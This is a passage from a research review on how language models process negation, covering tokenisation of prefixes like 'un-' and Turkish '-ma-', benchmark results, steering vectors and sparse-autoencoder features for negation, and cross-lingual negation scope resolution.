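A deleted *un-* was the hardest error for all three systems to detect. The two that write characters missed it most often, scoring 6 to 8 points below the BPE system, a wider gap than for either of the other deletions. Taken alone, this result suggests that a translation system is more likely to lose a prefix when it spells it out letter by letter.

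The last row weakens that reading, because the order reverses when the error is an extra *un-*. A general bias towards words without *un-* would explain both results, since it would make a system better at rejecting an extra *un-* and worse at detecting a missing one. Averaging the two directions removes most of this bias. The BPE system then scores 91.8% on *un-* against 88.8% and 89.7% for the other two, a lead of two to three points. Its lead on *nicht*, averaged in the same way, is also about two points, so the choice of tokens affects the prefix hardly more than it affects the separate word.

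The part of the network that reads the English is also twice as wide in the BPE system as in the others, while the character systems trained for two weeks instead of one and went through more than twice as many batches of text. Sennrich also divided each translation's score by the number of symbols in it, which affects the systems differently. Adding *un-* always makes a translation two symbols longer in the character systems, but it may not change the length in the BPE system, where *sicher* and *unsicher* could each be one token.

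The experiment compares long tokens with single letters, so it doesn't test whether good ways of splitting words work better than bad ones. The BPE system had a German vocabulary of 91,000 tokens, large enough to keep many *un-* words whole. Its higher score on deletions is not evidence that *un-* should have its own token, and may even reflect the benefit of leaving such words whole. All three systems are also recurrent networks, a design no longer used in language models.

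### "Incorrect" and "not correct"

The largest differences in how current models handle a negative prefix and a separate "not" come from a July 2026 benchmark. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) tested 29 models on simple English inferences with words like "probably" and "might". One item states that Savir must be at the party and asks whether it is correct that he will probably be there. Some versions negate the question by asking "Is it incorrect that…?" or "Is it not correct that…?". Others use "invalid" and "not valid". In the answer key, the two forms are equivalent, so if the inference holds, the right answer to both is "no".

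Over all the models, accuracy was 52.3% with the prefix and 33.6% with "not". Here are seven of the 29, in percentages:

| Model | Accuracy, prefix | Accuracy, "not" | "Yes" answers, prefix | "Yes" answers, "not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 77.6 | 13.7 | 9.9 | 75.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5 | 17.5 | 23.5 | 84.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.1 | 20.8 | 10.0 | 66.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 91.5 | 37.2 | 18.1 | 56.5 |
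| Qwen 3 32B | 66.6 | 26.3 | 37.2 | 51.2 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 35.1 | 35.9 | 82.7 | 88.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.7 | 59.1 | 31.1 | 17.1 |

The gap reaches 64 points for Gemma 4 12B, and 25 of the 29 models do better with the prefix. "Incorrect" is common enough that many large vocabularies probably keep it as a single token, with no separate token for the negation. If a separate, intact "not" were easier for a model to use, most models should do better with "not" than with the prefix.

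Hasan and colleagues offer a pragmatic explanation. "Is it not correct that he'll be there?" can be a neutral question, but it can also invite agreement, like "Isn't it correct that he'll be there?". Someone who reads it the second way answers "yes" to mean that he will be there, but that "yes" is wrong according to the answer key.

The scores support this explanation more strongly than the paper's remark that the wording confuses models. A confused model would score about 50% on yes-or-no questions, but Gemma 4 12B scores 13.7%, so it consistently gives the opposite of the expected answer. If the answer key for the "not" questions were reversed, Gemma 4 12B would score about 86%, Sonnet 4.6 about 83% and Opus 4.7 about 79%, all slightly higher than their scores with the prefix. The three models apparently follow the inference and read the question as a request for agreement.

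The pragmatic explanation fits one result less well. "Is it not probable that…?" could also invite agreement, yet average accuracy on it was 56.5%, similar to the forms with "false" and "incorrect", compared with 29.2% on "Does it not follow that…?". The explanation needs another reason why readers would take "not probable" literally more often than "not follow". Perhaps "not probable" sounds more like a fixed phrase meaning "improbable".

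Tokenisation can't explain the difference, since "not" is the same token in both questions. It can't explain the differences between model sizes either. The Qwen 3 models share a tokeniser, but their gap ranges from 40 points in favour of the prefix at 32B to 4 points in favour of "not" at 1.7B.

The figures for the weaker models provide little evidence about how they handle negation of any kind. Only nine of the 29 models beat chance on both the questions whose answer is "yes" and those whose answer is "no", and some give nearly the same answer to everything. Hasan and colleagues also turned off step-by-step reasoning where they could and scored only the first word of the answer. If allowed to reason, a model might detect the ambiguity and specify which question it is answering.

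### Czech, Turkish and Persian

Czech should be a good test, since it normally expresses "not" with the prefix *ne-*. Vrabcová and Sojka (2024), in *Negation Disrupts Compositionality in Language Models*, added negated hypotheses to CsFEVER, a Czech fact-checking dataset, and asked publicly available models whether the evidence supported them. The models made more reasoning errors when a statement contained a negation. Vrabcová and Sojka attribute this to how models build the meaning of a negated phrase from its parts, with *ne* contributing too little.

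That study compares negated statements with affirmative ones, so it can't separate the effect of the tokeniser from the general difficulty of negation. Models also have trouble with English "not", and the later *Negation* (2025) cites the Czech result as confirmation of a problem already known from other languages. To show that the tokeniser contributes, a study would have to compare Czech verbs whose *ne-* is a separate token with those whose *ne-* is merged with the stem.

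Nobody seems to have counted how often tokenisers keep negative affixes intact in Turkish, Persian, Swahili, Japanese or any other language besides English. General measures of how well tokens align with morphemes can't replace such a count, because they average the negative affix with all the others or, like MorphScore, join it to its neighbours. A Turkish count would also need to include several tenses of each verb, because the negative suffix changes form with tense.

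In sentiment research, Takhshid and Rahimi (2017), in *A rule based algorithm for detecting negative words in Persian*, wrote rules and a list of exceptions to find the seven prefixes that form negative words in Persian. For Turkish, *Investigating the Effect of Segmentation Methods on Neural Model based Sentiment Analysis* (2019) points out that reducing each word to its stem or dictionary form discards the negation, because the negation is a suffix. No model can recover a marker that preprocessing has removed, whereas a tokeniser that splits the suffix badly still leaves all its letters in the text.

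The closest thing to an audit outside English is an appendix to *BLiMPPI* (Güven, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), which tests words that normally need a negation nearby, such as Turkish *hiçbir şey*, "anything". *Ahmet hiçbir şey yapmadı*, "Ahmet didn't do anything", is grammatical, but it becomes ungrammatical with the affirmative *yaptı*. A model passes if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical version, which it can do reliably only if it detects the negation marker *-ma-*.

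Among the Goldfish models, which are small and each trained on 100 megabytes of text in a single language, the Turkish one scored lowest of 33 languages, at 62.7%, where guessing gives 50%. Güven and colleagues suspect that the tokeniser caused the low score. It starts both *duymadı*, "did not hear", and *duymayı*, "hearing" as an object, with the token "duyma". The *-ma-* negates the verb in the first word but turns it into a noun in the second, so "duyma" has the same ambiguity as "gelme".

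The tokeniser of another small model, from the ParalleLM series, splits the same words into "duy, madı" and "duy, mayı". That model scored 75.5% after training on less text. Both tokenisers fail the test for an intact marker, because neither produces "ma" as a token. But "madı" is nearly always negative, while "duyma" is ambiguous, and an isolated "ma" would be equally ambiguous. If the tokenisers explain the difference in scores, merging the marker with its neighbour can be harmless or even helpful, provided the resulting token has one meaning.

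Güven and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, based on one pair of word forms and two models that also differ in their training. They argue that prefixes are safer than suffixes because tokenisers split words most reliably at the start. The small Persian model's score of 89.3% is consistent with that argument, but the small Czech model's 74.5% is no better than ParalleLM's score in Turkish.

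Training on more text removed most of the difficulty. The Goldfish model trained on a gigabyte of Turkish scored 93.2%, and twelve larger multilingual models averaged 94.6%, with Gemma 3 27B at 97.8%. These models can apply the rule that *hiçbir şey* needs a negative verb. The test doesn't measure whether they interpret the sentence correctly, so they may still make mistakes in using the negation after detecting it.

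## How do models recover meaning from badly cut words?

The larger models did well on the Turkish *hiçbir şey* test even though their tokenisers ignore grammar. One possible reason is that a model can put the pieces of a badly cut word back together in its first layers, before later layers use the word.

### Rebuilding a word in the early layers

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (32 in Llama 2 7B). In each layer, attention copies information from earlier tokens into later ones, and then a feed-forward network works on each token separately, adding information that the model stored in its weights during training.

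Information moves only from left to right, so only the last token of a word can receive information from all the others. If a tokeniser cuts "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", the vector at "appiness" is the first that can represent the whole word.

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested whether Llama 2 7B recovers a whole word at the last of its pieces. They took words that are single tokens for the model, such as "cats", and cut them at random into pieces such as "ca" and "ts". At each layer, they checked which vocabulary entry was closest to the vector at the last piece. The closest entry was the original word more than 80% of the time at layer 15, and in at least one layer for 93.2% of the words.

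Words that normally take several tokens have no vocabulary entry to compare with, so Kaplan and colleagues put the last token's vector into a new prompt and asked the model to repeat the word. Using vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model spelled out the right word 64% of the time. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's vector worked. The model might still derive the meaning of these words from their parts, even if it can't reproduce them from one vector.

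Models rebuild a split word in two stages. In the first two or three layers, the last token of a two-token word attends heavily to the token before it, and then this attention drops by up to 90%. Next, the feed-forward networks add a representation of the whole word. To test this second stage, Kaplan and colleagues cut words like "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and deleted the few feed-forward contributions that resembled the whole word. The share of words the model recovered fell from 85% to 18%, while deleting the same number of contributions at random made almost no difference.

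The deletions also affected how well the model could use a word. Llama 2 named the capitals of 95% of countries when the country's name was one token and 88% when Kaplan and colleagues split the name into two. Deleting the contributions that carried the country's name lowered the score to 41%, compared with 74% after random deletions.

This retrieval of whole words may explain why English models whose tokenisers split words badly still recognise most negative affixes. But a model can only retrieve a word that appeared often enough in training for it to store. For rarer words, including many forms of Turkish verbs, it has to derive the meaning from the pieces.

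Most of this evidence is about English and Llama 2, though three other models showed a similar pattern on the words cut at random. *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (2025) sorts six models into three groups by how they combine the pieces of a word, so the details probably vary between models.

An experiment on Arabic suggests that Llama 2 builds usable vectors for whole words even though its tokeniser splits them into small pieces. Kaplan and colleagues gave the model new single tokens for frequent Arabic words, using vectors it had already built from the pieces. Its accuracy at predicting the next token hardly changed, going from 53.5% to 53.2%.

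*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that, in the models it examined, the first four layers had to reassemble fragmented Arabic words before they could process meaning, which weakened the signals passed to later layers. By layers 5 and 6, Arabic nevertheless had the same internal representations as the other languages.

### Cuts the model has never seen

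A tokeniser always cuts a given word the same way, but its vocabulary usually allows many other cuts. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave trained models English text cut in unfamiliar ways, either at random or into single characters, and measured how much of their performance they kept on 20 benchmarks. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) repeated the experiment on six tasks in 27 languages. The table shows what share of its score each model lost on average.

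| Model | Text | Loss, random cuts (%) | Loss, single characters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | English | 6.6 | 9.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | English | 12.3 | 20.6 |
| OLMo 2 7B | English | 26.9 | 38.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 27 languages | 9.9 | 20.9 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27 languages | 11.4 | 16.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27 languages | 23.8 | 41.0 |

Qwen 2.5 lost little performance, even though it had not been trained on text cut this way. Llama 3.1, which both studies tested, lost about twice as much in the multilingual study as in the other. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but Ghosh and Jyothi also found that English was more stable than languages such as German, French and Portuguese when they made the cuts finer.

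They report that languages whose words already take more tokens are the most sensitive to unfamiliar cuts. The reported averages leave out nine of the worst cases, including Tamil, Telugu and Bengali. Qwen's tokeniser already cuts text in these languages into nearly single characters, so there was hardly any other way to cut it.

The English averages also hide large drops on Winograd, a set of questions about which noun a pronoun refers to. When the models had to read single characters, Qwen 2.5 fell from 72.4% to 45.8%, where guessing would give about 50%, and Llama 3.1 fell from 74.4% to 61.4%. This matters for negation because the answer to a Winograd question often depends on one word in the sentence, much as the answer to a question about a negated statement depends on "not". However, none of the 20 benchmarks tests negation specifically.

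Some failures have more to do with how a model writes its answer than with how it reads the prompt. Zheng and colleagues found that models trained only to continue text, not to follow instructions, produced near-gibberish when the prompt was cut into characters. One answer began "I aam glade tio hear" but still responded to the question. The researchers suggest that models treat the strange cuts as misspellings. A model that only continues text imitates them, while one trained to follow instructions replies in normal spelling.

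A model can even do better with cuts other than the ones it was trained on. Llama 3.1 normally groups the digits of a number in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes "100", "000", "0". Grouping them from the right, as people do, raised its accuracy on sums with ten-digit numbers from 36.5% to 70.2%, with no further training. Llama 2 similarly improved when a hyphen separated the negative prefix.

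Both studies test models more harshly than ordinary bad tokenisation does. If a Turkish tokeniser always produces "gelm" and "edi", that pair recurs throughout training and the model can learn what it means. Rare verbs are closer to these experiments, since their pieces may never have appeared together before. The damage is also partly reversible. Ghosh and Jyothi made models more robust by training them briefly on text cut in several ways, and doing this in English alone helped in other languages too.

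### Verb forms in Turkish and Hebrew

Samo and Merlo (2026), in *Modelling the Morphology of Verbal Paradigms*, tested whether a model's vectors still distinguish the forms of a verb after different kinds of cuts. They studied voice, not negation. The Turkish verb *yaz-*, "write", has the active form *yazdı* "wrote", the passive *yazıldı* "was written", the causative *yazdırdı* "had someone write", and *yazdırıldı*, which combines the causative and passive suffixes. Hebrew makes similar distinctions by changing the pattern around the root, so the passive of *katav* "wrote" is *nixtav* "was written", and the passive of *hixtiv* "dictated" is *huxtav* "was dictated".

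The task is a puzzle that gives three pairs of sentences, each illustrating one voice, and the first sentence of a fourth pair. The solver must choose the missing sentence from four candidates, one in each voice. Samo and Merlo averaged the language models' vectors for all the tokens in each sentence, then trained a small separate network to solve the puzzle from these averages.

They compared a model made for each language, BERTurk for Turkish and AlephBERT for Hebrew, with a version of Google's ELECTRA that they call multilingual:

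| Language and model | Tokens per verb | Tokens per sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish, BERTurk | 1.9 | 16 |
| Turkish, ELECTRA | 5.2 | 32 |
| Hebrew, AlephBERT | 1.3 | 31 |
| Hebrew, ELECTRA | 5.1 | 103 |

In Turkish, the two models did about equally well, although one keeps most of the verb together and the other cuts it into pieces of about two letters. In Hebrew, AlephBERT's vectors gave an average F1 of 0.835, while ELECTRA's gave 0.333, not far above the 0.25 expected from guessing.

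Samo and Merlo attribute the difference to the structure of the languages. Turkish adds a visible suffix for each voice, so the suffix's letters are available to the model whether they are in one long token or spread over several short ones. In Hebrew, the voice lies in the relation between the root and the pattern, and they suggest that cutting a word into letters obscures this relation. The two causative forms, for example, can begin with the same letter and differ by a single letter inside the word.

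Their second experiment weakens this explanation. When they reduced each sentence to its verb, ELECTRA did nearly as well as AlephBERT in Hebrew, even though the verbs were still cut letter by letter. It still confused the two causatives but kept most of the information about voice. Much of the earlier failure must therefore come from the rest of the sentence. The Hebrew sentences are also long, and the verb supplies only about 5% of the tokens in ELECTRA's average, compared with 16% in Turkish.

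Training data is another possible cause. The ELECTRA checkpoint they name appears to be Google's original English model, whose vocabulary contains little Hebrew beyond single letters. If so, it may score poorly on Hebrew because its training data had little Hebrew, not because of how it cuts Hebrew words. Its good Turkish score would mean that the puzzle can be solved from the letters of the suffixes with little knowledge of Turkish.

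AlephBERT averages 1.3 tokens per Hebrew verb, leaving most forms whole, so its success does not show that Hebrew needs cuts at morpheme boundaries. *Morphemes without Borders* (2026) tested seven models on producing new Arabic forms from roots and patterns, and concluded that cuts at morpheme boundaries were neither necessary nor sufficient.

The most frequent of BERTurk's tokens in the passive verbs is "madı", which fuses the negative suffix with the past tense ending. The more successful of the two small models' tokenisers produced the same token in the *hiçbir şey* test.

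### Adding and removing "not" inside a model

It is hard to tell from a model's answers alone whether it has rebuilt a negation, so Nguyen and colleagues changed the negation inside the model and observed what happened to its translations. They wrote pairs of sentences that differ only in polarity (whether a sentence is negated or affirmative), such as "We will finish the chapter tonight" and "We will not finish the chapter tonight". They wrote pairs in English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese, and the pairs used to build the method shared no verbs or adjectives with those used to test it.

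For 150 pairs in one language, they recorded the vector at the negated word, **h**_neg, and at the same word in the affirmative sentence, **h**_pos. The average difference is a "negation direction":

**d** = average of (**h**_neg − **h**_pos)

While the model translated a new sentence, they added a multiple of **d** to the vector of every token in that sentence, at one layer:

**h**′ = **h** + α**d**

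A positive α should make the model translate an affirmative sentence as a negated one, and a negative α should do the reverse. An attempt succeeded only if the translation had the opposite polarity, was in the right language, wasn't garbled and otherwise kept the content of the original sentence. Sentences whose polarity the model got wrong without interference didn't count. Human evaluators agreed with the automatic scoring on 96.5% of the outputs they checked.

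With each direction applied to its own language, the success rates in percent, averaged over the four languages and rounded, were:

| Model | Adding negation | Removing negation | Weakest single result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 80 | 88 | 65 (adding, Vietnamese) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 93 | 94 | 83 (adding, Vietnamese) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 94 | 97 | 84 (adding, French) |
| Qwen 3 4B | 81 | 96 | 60 (adding, French) |
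| Qwen 3.5 9B | 97 | 95 | 93 (removing, English) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91 | 89 | 75 (removing, Vietnamese) |

Random directions of the same length never added a negation and removed an existing one in at most 8% of cases, so disturbing the model doesn't fully explain the effect.

A direction from one language also works in the others. On average across the language pairs, it added negation in 80.0% to 95.1% of cases, depending on the model, and removed it in 79.7% to 94.7%. The weakest results came from the French direction, which added negation to Vietnamese test sentences only 45% to 81% of the time and, in Llama 3.1, removed it from 43% of English sentences. The directions from different languages are roughly similar, with cosine similarities of 0.48 to 0.82, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

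The method worked best in the early to middle layers, which is also where models rebuild words. A simple classifier could distinguish negated sentences from affirmative ones over a much wider range of layers. A layer can therefore contain information about polarity even when changing that information no longer affects the translation.

However, Nguyen and colleagues tried only α values of 2, 4 and 6, so even their smallest change was twice the average difference a real "not" makes. At layer 4 of Gemma 3 4B, an α of 2 added negation to 9.2% of English sentences, and an α of 4 added it to 96.9%. The experiment shows that the direction can control polarity, but a model may normally use other signals as well.

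### A single feature for negation

Nguyen and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder to look for something more specific than an average difference. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks a model's vectors down into a few active "features" out of many thousands, each ideally corresponding to one concept. They used only English sentences to select one feature in each of three models, then added or subtracted that feature alone.

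In Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3.5 9B, a single feature reversed the polarity in at least 91% of cases in all four languages. Llama 3.1's feature was weaker in Vietnamese, where it added negation in 72.0% of cases and removed it in 57.1%.

The Gemma feature essentially detects negation markers. In 150 negated sentences per language, it was active on *không* and *pas* 150 times each, and it was never active on either word in the affirmative sentences. In Chinese, it was active on 不 by itself 78 times and on the fused token 我不, "I not", 18 times. Qwen's feature was active on both 不 and 不爱, "not love".

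These fused tokens are the best direct evidence here that a model can find a negation marker without a separate token for it. They are also an easy case, because 不 is at the edge of the token and the combinations are common. A rare Turkish verb with *-me-* split between two tokens would be harder.

The results also held in Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian, which were not used to choose the directions or features. With the English direction, the three models added negation in at least 85.6% of cases and removed it in at least 88.0%. The single features succeeded in at least 86.9% of cases in Gemma and Qwen, and 77.2% in Llama.

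Gemma and Qwen still did well on 216 longer sentences adapted from a standard translation test, but Llama, using the English direction, added negation to only 58% to 67% of the Vietnamese, French and Chinese sentences.

The result is limited because the test sentences in all of these languages negate with a separate word. Russian *не* is related to the Czech prefix *ne-* but stands apart from the verb. Nguyen and colleagues studied only explicit markers in translation and left prefixes such as *un-* and *im-* for future work.

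They have one small result on prefixes. Models sometimes translated a Chinese sentence containing 不 using a word with a negative prefix, such as "unclear" or "dissatisfied", or an opposite such as "rarely". In 30 of 44 such cases, subtracting the negation direction reversed the meaning, for example from "This projector is unclear" to "This projector is clear". The negation direction can therefore lead a model to write a negative prefix. But the negation in the Chinese sentences was a separate word, so this doesn't show what happens when a model has to read a negative prefix.

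### How much do languages share?

An earlier study found a less clear pattern. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, examined grammatical features in Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B, a model designed for 23 languages. For each language and concept, they trained a classifier on the model's vectors and found the 32 features that most influenced the classifier. They then counted how many of these features the languages shared.

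For some concepts, such as grammatical number, the overlap reached 50%. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender. Negation fitted the pattern less well. Brinkmann and colleagues mention it as an exception to the general agreement between the two models, and Nguyen and colleagues describe the sharing they found as weak.

The two findings can both be right because they measure different things. If two languages share one negation feature and each has 31 others of its own, the overlap is 1 out of 63, or less than 2%. That one feature could still be strong enough to reverse a translation in both languages. Brinkmann and colleagues changed tense, gender and number in translations but didn't try negation, so they didn't test this. They also looked only at the middle layer, while Nguyen and colleagues got their best results with Gemma's single feature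 at layer 4.

The choice of languages may also matter. Nguyen and colleagues used only separate words for "not", but the 23 languages include Czech, Turkish and Persian, which put the ordinary "not" inside the verb. Models might represent a negative affix with partly different features from a separate word, especially where the tokeniser fuses the affix with a tense ending. One could test this by applying the English direction to Czech or Turkish verbs, some with an intact negative marker and some with a broken one.

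## Can models find what a negation applies to in different languages?

A model can detect a "not" and still apply it to the wrong part of the sentence. Researchers test for this with a task called scope resolution. The model first finds the negation marker, then labels each remaining word as inside or outside the marker's scope, which is the part of the sentence it negates.

Studies usually report F1 over individual words, so a predicted scope with one wrong word still gets most of the credit. Some also report the share of scopes that are exactly right. Most studies tell the model where the negation marker is before it looks for the scope, so mistakes in finding the marker don't affect the scope score.

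### Labels for words, predictions for tokens

Much of the English training data comes from Sherlock Holmes stories, the biomedical texts of BioScope and the product reviews of the SFU Review Corpus. Of these, only the Sherlock Holmes collection labels affixes such as *im-* as negation markers.

The labels belong to words or affixes, but a BERT-type model makes a prediction for each token. Khandelwal and Sawant (2019), in *NegBERT*, give the example "I am not impolite", where BERT's tokeniser splits "impolite" into "im" and "polite". For training, they copy each word's label to all of its tokens, so "im" and "polite" both get the label "affix", although only "im" is the marker. They then average the token predictions to get one label per word. If the model gave "im" a 0.9 probability of being an affix marker and "polite" 0.3, the word would get 0.6. Averaging worked better than using only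 the first token's prediction.

This works for a word split into several tokens, but not for a token whose parts need different labels. In Turkish *gelmedi*, *-me-* is the marker and *gel-* is in its scope, so the token "gelme" would need both labels. The fused Chinese token 我不, "I not", has the same problem, because 不 is the marker and the subject 我 is in its scope. NegBERT avoids the conflict by labelling whole words and finding markers and their scopes in separate steps. "Impolite" can be a marker in the first step and part of the scope in the second, but the labels can't show which part of the word is the marker and which is in its scope.

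Khandelwal and Sawant tried two ways of indicating the negation marker's position to the model. One replaces the whole word containing the marker with a special symbol, so "impolite" loses "polite", the part that is negated. The other keeps the word and puts the symbol before it. Keeping the word raised F1 from 89.5 to 92.4 on the Sherlock test. Losing stems like "polite" explains at most part of this gain, because keeping the marker also helped on BioScope's abstracts (95.7 against 93.0), where no affixes are labelled.

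Replacing the marker also makes the scope test useless for studying how tokenisers cut negation markers, because the model never sees the marker's tokens.

### Early tests across languages

Fancellu and colleagues trained models on 981 negations from Sherlock Holmes stories in English and tested them on 341 from the Chinese translation. Their best model in F1 combined a network that reads the words in order with one that follows the grammatical links between them:

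| Training and test language | F1 | Exact scopes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English, tested on English | 88.8 | 62.0 |
| Chinese, tested on Chinese | 79.6 | 40.5 |
| English, tested on Chinese | 72.5 | 21.0 |

The model trained on English labelled most Chinese words correctly but got only half as many scopes exactly right as the model trained on Chinese. Both models worked with whole words, so no learned vocabulary could split a negation marker. However, a separate program first had to divide the Chinese text into words.

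Multilingual BERT-type models made it possible to transfer more. Shaitarova and Rinaldi (2021), in *Negation typology and general representation models for cross-lingual zero-shot negation scope resolution*, trained NegBERT-style systems on one language and tested them on others. These are the F1 scores with XLM-R, the better of their two underlying models:

| Trained on | French | Spanish | Russian |
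|---|---|---|---|
| English | 83.2 | 78.8 | 86.5 |
| French | – | 78.2 | 80.1 |
| Spanish | 79.8 | – | 86.7 |

Spanish transferred best to Russian, as expected given that the two languages negate in similar ways, but its lead over English was only 0.2 points, or 1.5 points when the training sets were the same size. Both leads are weak evidence because the Russian test has just 120 sentences with negation, all labelled by one person. The test also leaves out negative affixes.

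XLM-R beat multilingual BERT in every language pair. The two models have different tokenisers, but XLM-R was also trained on far more text, so the comparison doesn't show that its tokeniser is better.

The largest differences in Christen, Shaitarova and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving Legalese*, come from the type of training text. They labelled about 1,000 sentences each from German, French and Italian court decisions, plus 208 from Swiss decisions in German, again without affixes. The table gives F1 averaged over nine models:

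| Test set | Trained on older English and French data | Trained on court decisions in the other languages | Trained on everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 69.0 | 86.3 | 89.9 |
| Italian | 69.6 | 83.2 | 86.5 |
| German (Germany) | 69.5 | 85.1 | 94.7 |
| German (Switzerland) | 57.0 | 73.1 | 89.0 |

Models did much better on French court decisions when trained on German and Italian court decisions than when trained on the older collections, even though the older collections included French clinical texts. Matching the type of text and the labelling rules mattered more than matching the language.

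Christen and colleagues also tested ChatGPT-3.5, a model now several generations old, on the task. It averaged 20 to 25, depending on how many examples the prompt contained.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Hammerla, Lücking and colleagues (2025), in *D-Neg*, covered the most languages. Their system adds grammatical information to a BERT-type model. They translated the English collections into ten languages by machine and moved the labels over by matching each English word with its translation. When D-Neg was tested on the same collection it had learned from, its average scores were:

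| Language | Finding markers | Finding scope |
|---|---|---|
| English | 96.2 | 95.3 |
| Dutch | 91.4 | 86.9 |
| German | 90.9 | 84.2 |
| Italian | 90.3 | 88.4 |
| Spanish | 90.1 | 82.9 |
| French | 87.8 | 86.6 |
| Russian | 87.8 | 84.2 |
| Hindi | 81.5 | 72.1 |
| Arabic | 80.3 | 76.9 |
| Chinese | 64.2 | 62.5 |
| Japanese | 57.4 | 52.2 |

These are macro F1 scores, which average the F1 for words with the label and the F1 for words without it. A model that labels no words still scores about 50, so these scores look higher than the F1 scores in the other studies.

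The Chinese score for markers is the average of two scores of 100 and five of about 50. One of the 100s is for a test set that had no labelled markers left after translation, which counts as a perfect score. The other is for tutoring dialogues, where the model found every marker. In the other five test sets, it found almost none. Hammerla and colleagues explain that many Chinese and Japanese examples lost their labels when the words were matched, so the models learned to predict that there was no negation. The scores are therefore weak evidence about whether negation is harder to process in these languages.

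A German test from October 2026 avoids translated test sentences. Schrottenbacher, Hammerla and colleagues (2026), in *InterView-C*, had people label 1,422 sentences from transcribed survey interviews. They trained D-Neg on part of this data and compared it with the versions trained on translated collections:

| Training data | F1, markers | F1, scope |
|---|---|---|
| German interviews | 88 | 66 |
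| Translated Sherlock stories | 81 | 53 |
| Translated product reviews (SFU) | 82 | 34 |
| Translated tutoring dialogues | 11 | 61 |
| Translated biomedical abstracts | 58 | 49 |

All the versions found nearly every instance of *nicht* "not" and *nie* "never". They differed on the 12 rarer markers, of which the model trained on interviews found about eight and the strongest translated version found two. The test contains only 37 negations, so small gaps are unreliable. Schrottenbacher and colleagues also warn that the training sets differ in subject matter, labelling rules and translation all at once.

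For models that write text, the way they have to give their answer can matter more than the sentence. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, showed two models ten English examples each, with no instructions, and asked for the scope in four formats. Here is how often they were right, in percent:

| Answer format | GPT-J 6B | Qwen3-4B |
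|---|---|---|
| Copy out the words in the scope | 56.9 | 76.0 |
| Put brackets around the scope | 22.6 | 69.8 |
| Give the last word of the scope | 24.5 | 32.6 |
| List a 0 or 1 for each token | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen3-4B could often copy out the scope, so the zeros don't mean that it couldn't identify it. The paper's sample answer has 11 labels for a sentence with seven words, a full stop and two tags around "not". The labels don't match the words one to one, so a model would have to work out from the examples what each label refers to.

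Yanaka and Yamamoto also condensed the ten examples into a single vector and inserted it into the model in place of the examples. At best, this recovered 80 to 90% of the correct answers for finding markers, but no more than about 50% for finding scope. Nguyen and colleagues could add or remove a negation with a single direction. Together, the results suggest that the presence of a negation is easier to capture in one vector than its scope.

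None of these studies tests a large model from 2026. Hammerla and colleagues prompted Gemma 3 1B in English, but it scored only slightly above 50 on either step. The newest scores are for small models, and a frontier model could do much better.

### What causes the errors

Differences in labelling rules account for many of the errors. The French clinical collection leaves the subject of a negated verb out of the scope, as BioScope normally does, while the Sherlock collection includes it. In Shaitarova and Rinaldi's test, models trained on the French data persistently left out the subject in Russian text. Models trained only on the older collections often left out the subject in court decisions too, in Christen and colleagues' study.

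This effect can be large even within English. When Khandelwal and Sawant trained NegBERT on BioScope's abstracts instead of Sherlock, its F1 on the Sherlock test fell from 92.4 to 75.6, although the language and tokeniser stayed the same. Some of the drop comes from the change of subject matter, but these tests can't show how much, because the annotation rules changed too.

Word order is harder to assess. English and Chinese have similar word order, and Fancellu and colleagues found that their sequential network relied heavily on punctuation. When trained on English and tested on Chinese, it got 27% of scopes exactly right if punctuation marked their edges and 5% if it didn't. Their best model also failed every time on sentences like "I don't think he should come", where the "not" is next to "think" but negates "he should come". Interpreting such sentences requires knowing how verbs like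 "think" behave, whatever the word order.

Christen and colleagues report that their models also struggled with sentences where the negation's scope has a gap, which were rare in training. For example, one German court decision allows termination "only at the end of the contract and not at an earlier time". The scope includes the start of the sentence and "at an earlier time", but skips "only at the end of the contract".

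Markers with more than one part raise a related problem. English "not" can correspond to both *ne* and *pas* in French, so moving labels between the languages requires matching one word with two. Hammerla and colleagues found that this matching was generally worse for the Romance languages than for German and Dutch, and worse still for Russian, which requires a negated verb alongside words like "nobody". The XLM-R model trained on English also made mistakes with these words in Russian, treating the negative pronoun as part of the scope instead of as a marker in 9 of the 19 sentences that contained one. The models trained on Spanish and French didn't do this.

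Only a few errors seem to come from how the text is divided. The Chinese word 没有 can mean "have not", where both characters form the marker, or "there is not", where 没 is the marker and 有 is the verb in its scope. Fancellu and colleagues found eight cases in which their system failed to distinguish the two and put the whole of 没有 in the scope. If the program that divides the text keeps 没有 as one word, no single label is right for the second meaning. This is the same conflict as in "gelme", except that a word-segmentation program causes it rather than a language model's vocabulary.

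Hammerla and colleagues blame "suboptimal tokenization" for poor matching of Chinese labels. The poor matching damages the training data before the model learns from it, so it doesn't show that the model misreads badly tokenized words.

Christen and colleagues suggest another link to tokenisation. After training on French and Italian court decisions, the small model DistilmBERT scored only 58.7 on German, while multilingual BERT scored 81.4. They suspect that DistilmBERT's vocabulary, which distinguishes capital letters, shares fewer tokens between German and the other two languages. But XLM-R also distinguishes capitals and had the best average in this test, so capitals can't be the whole explanation.

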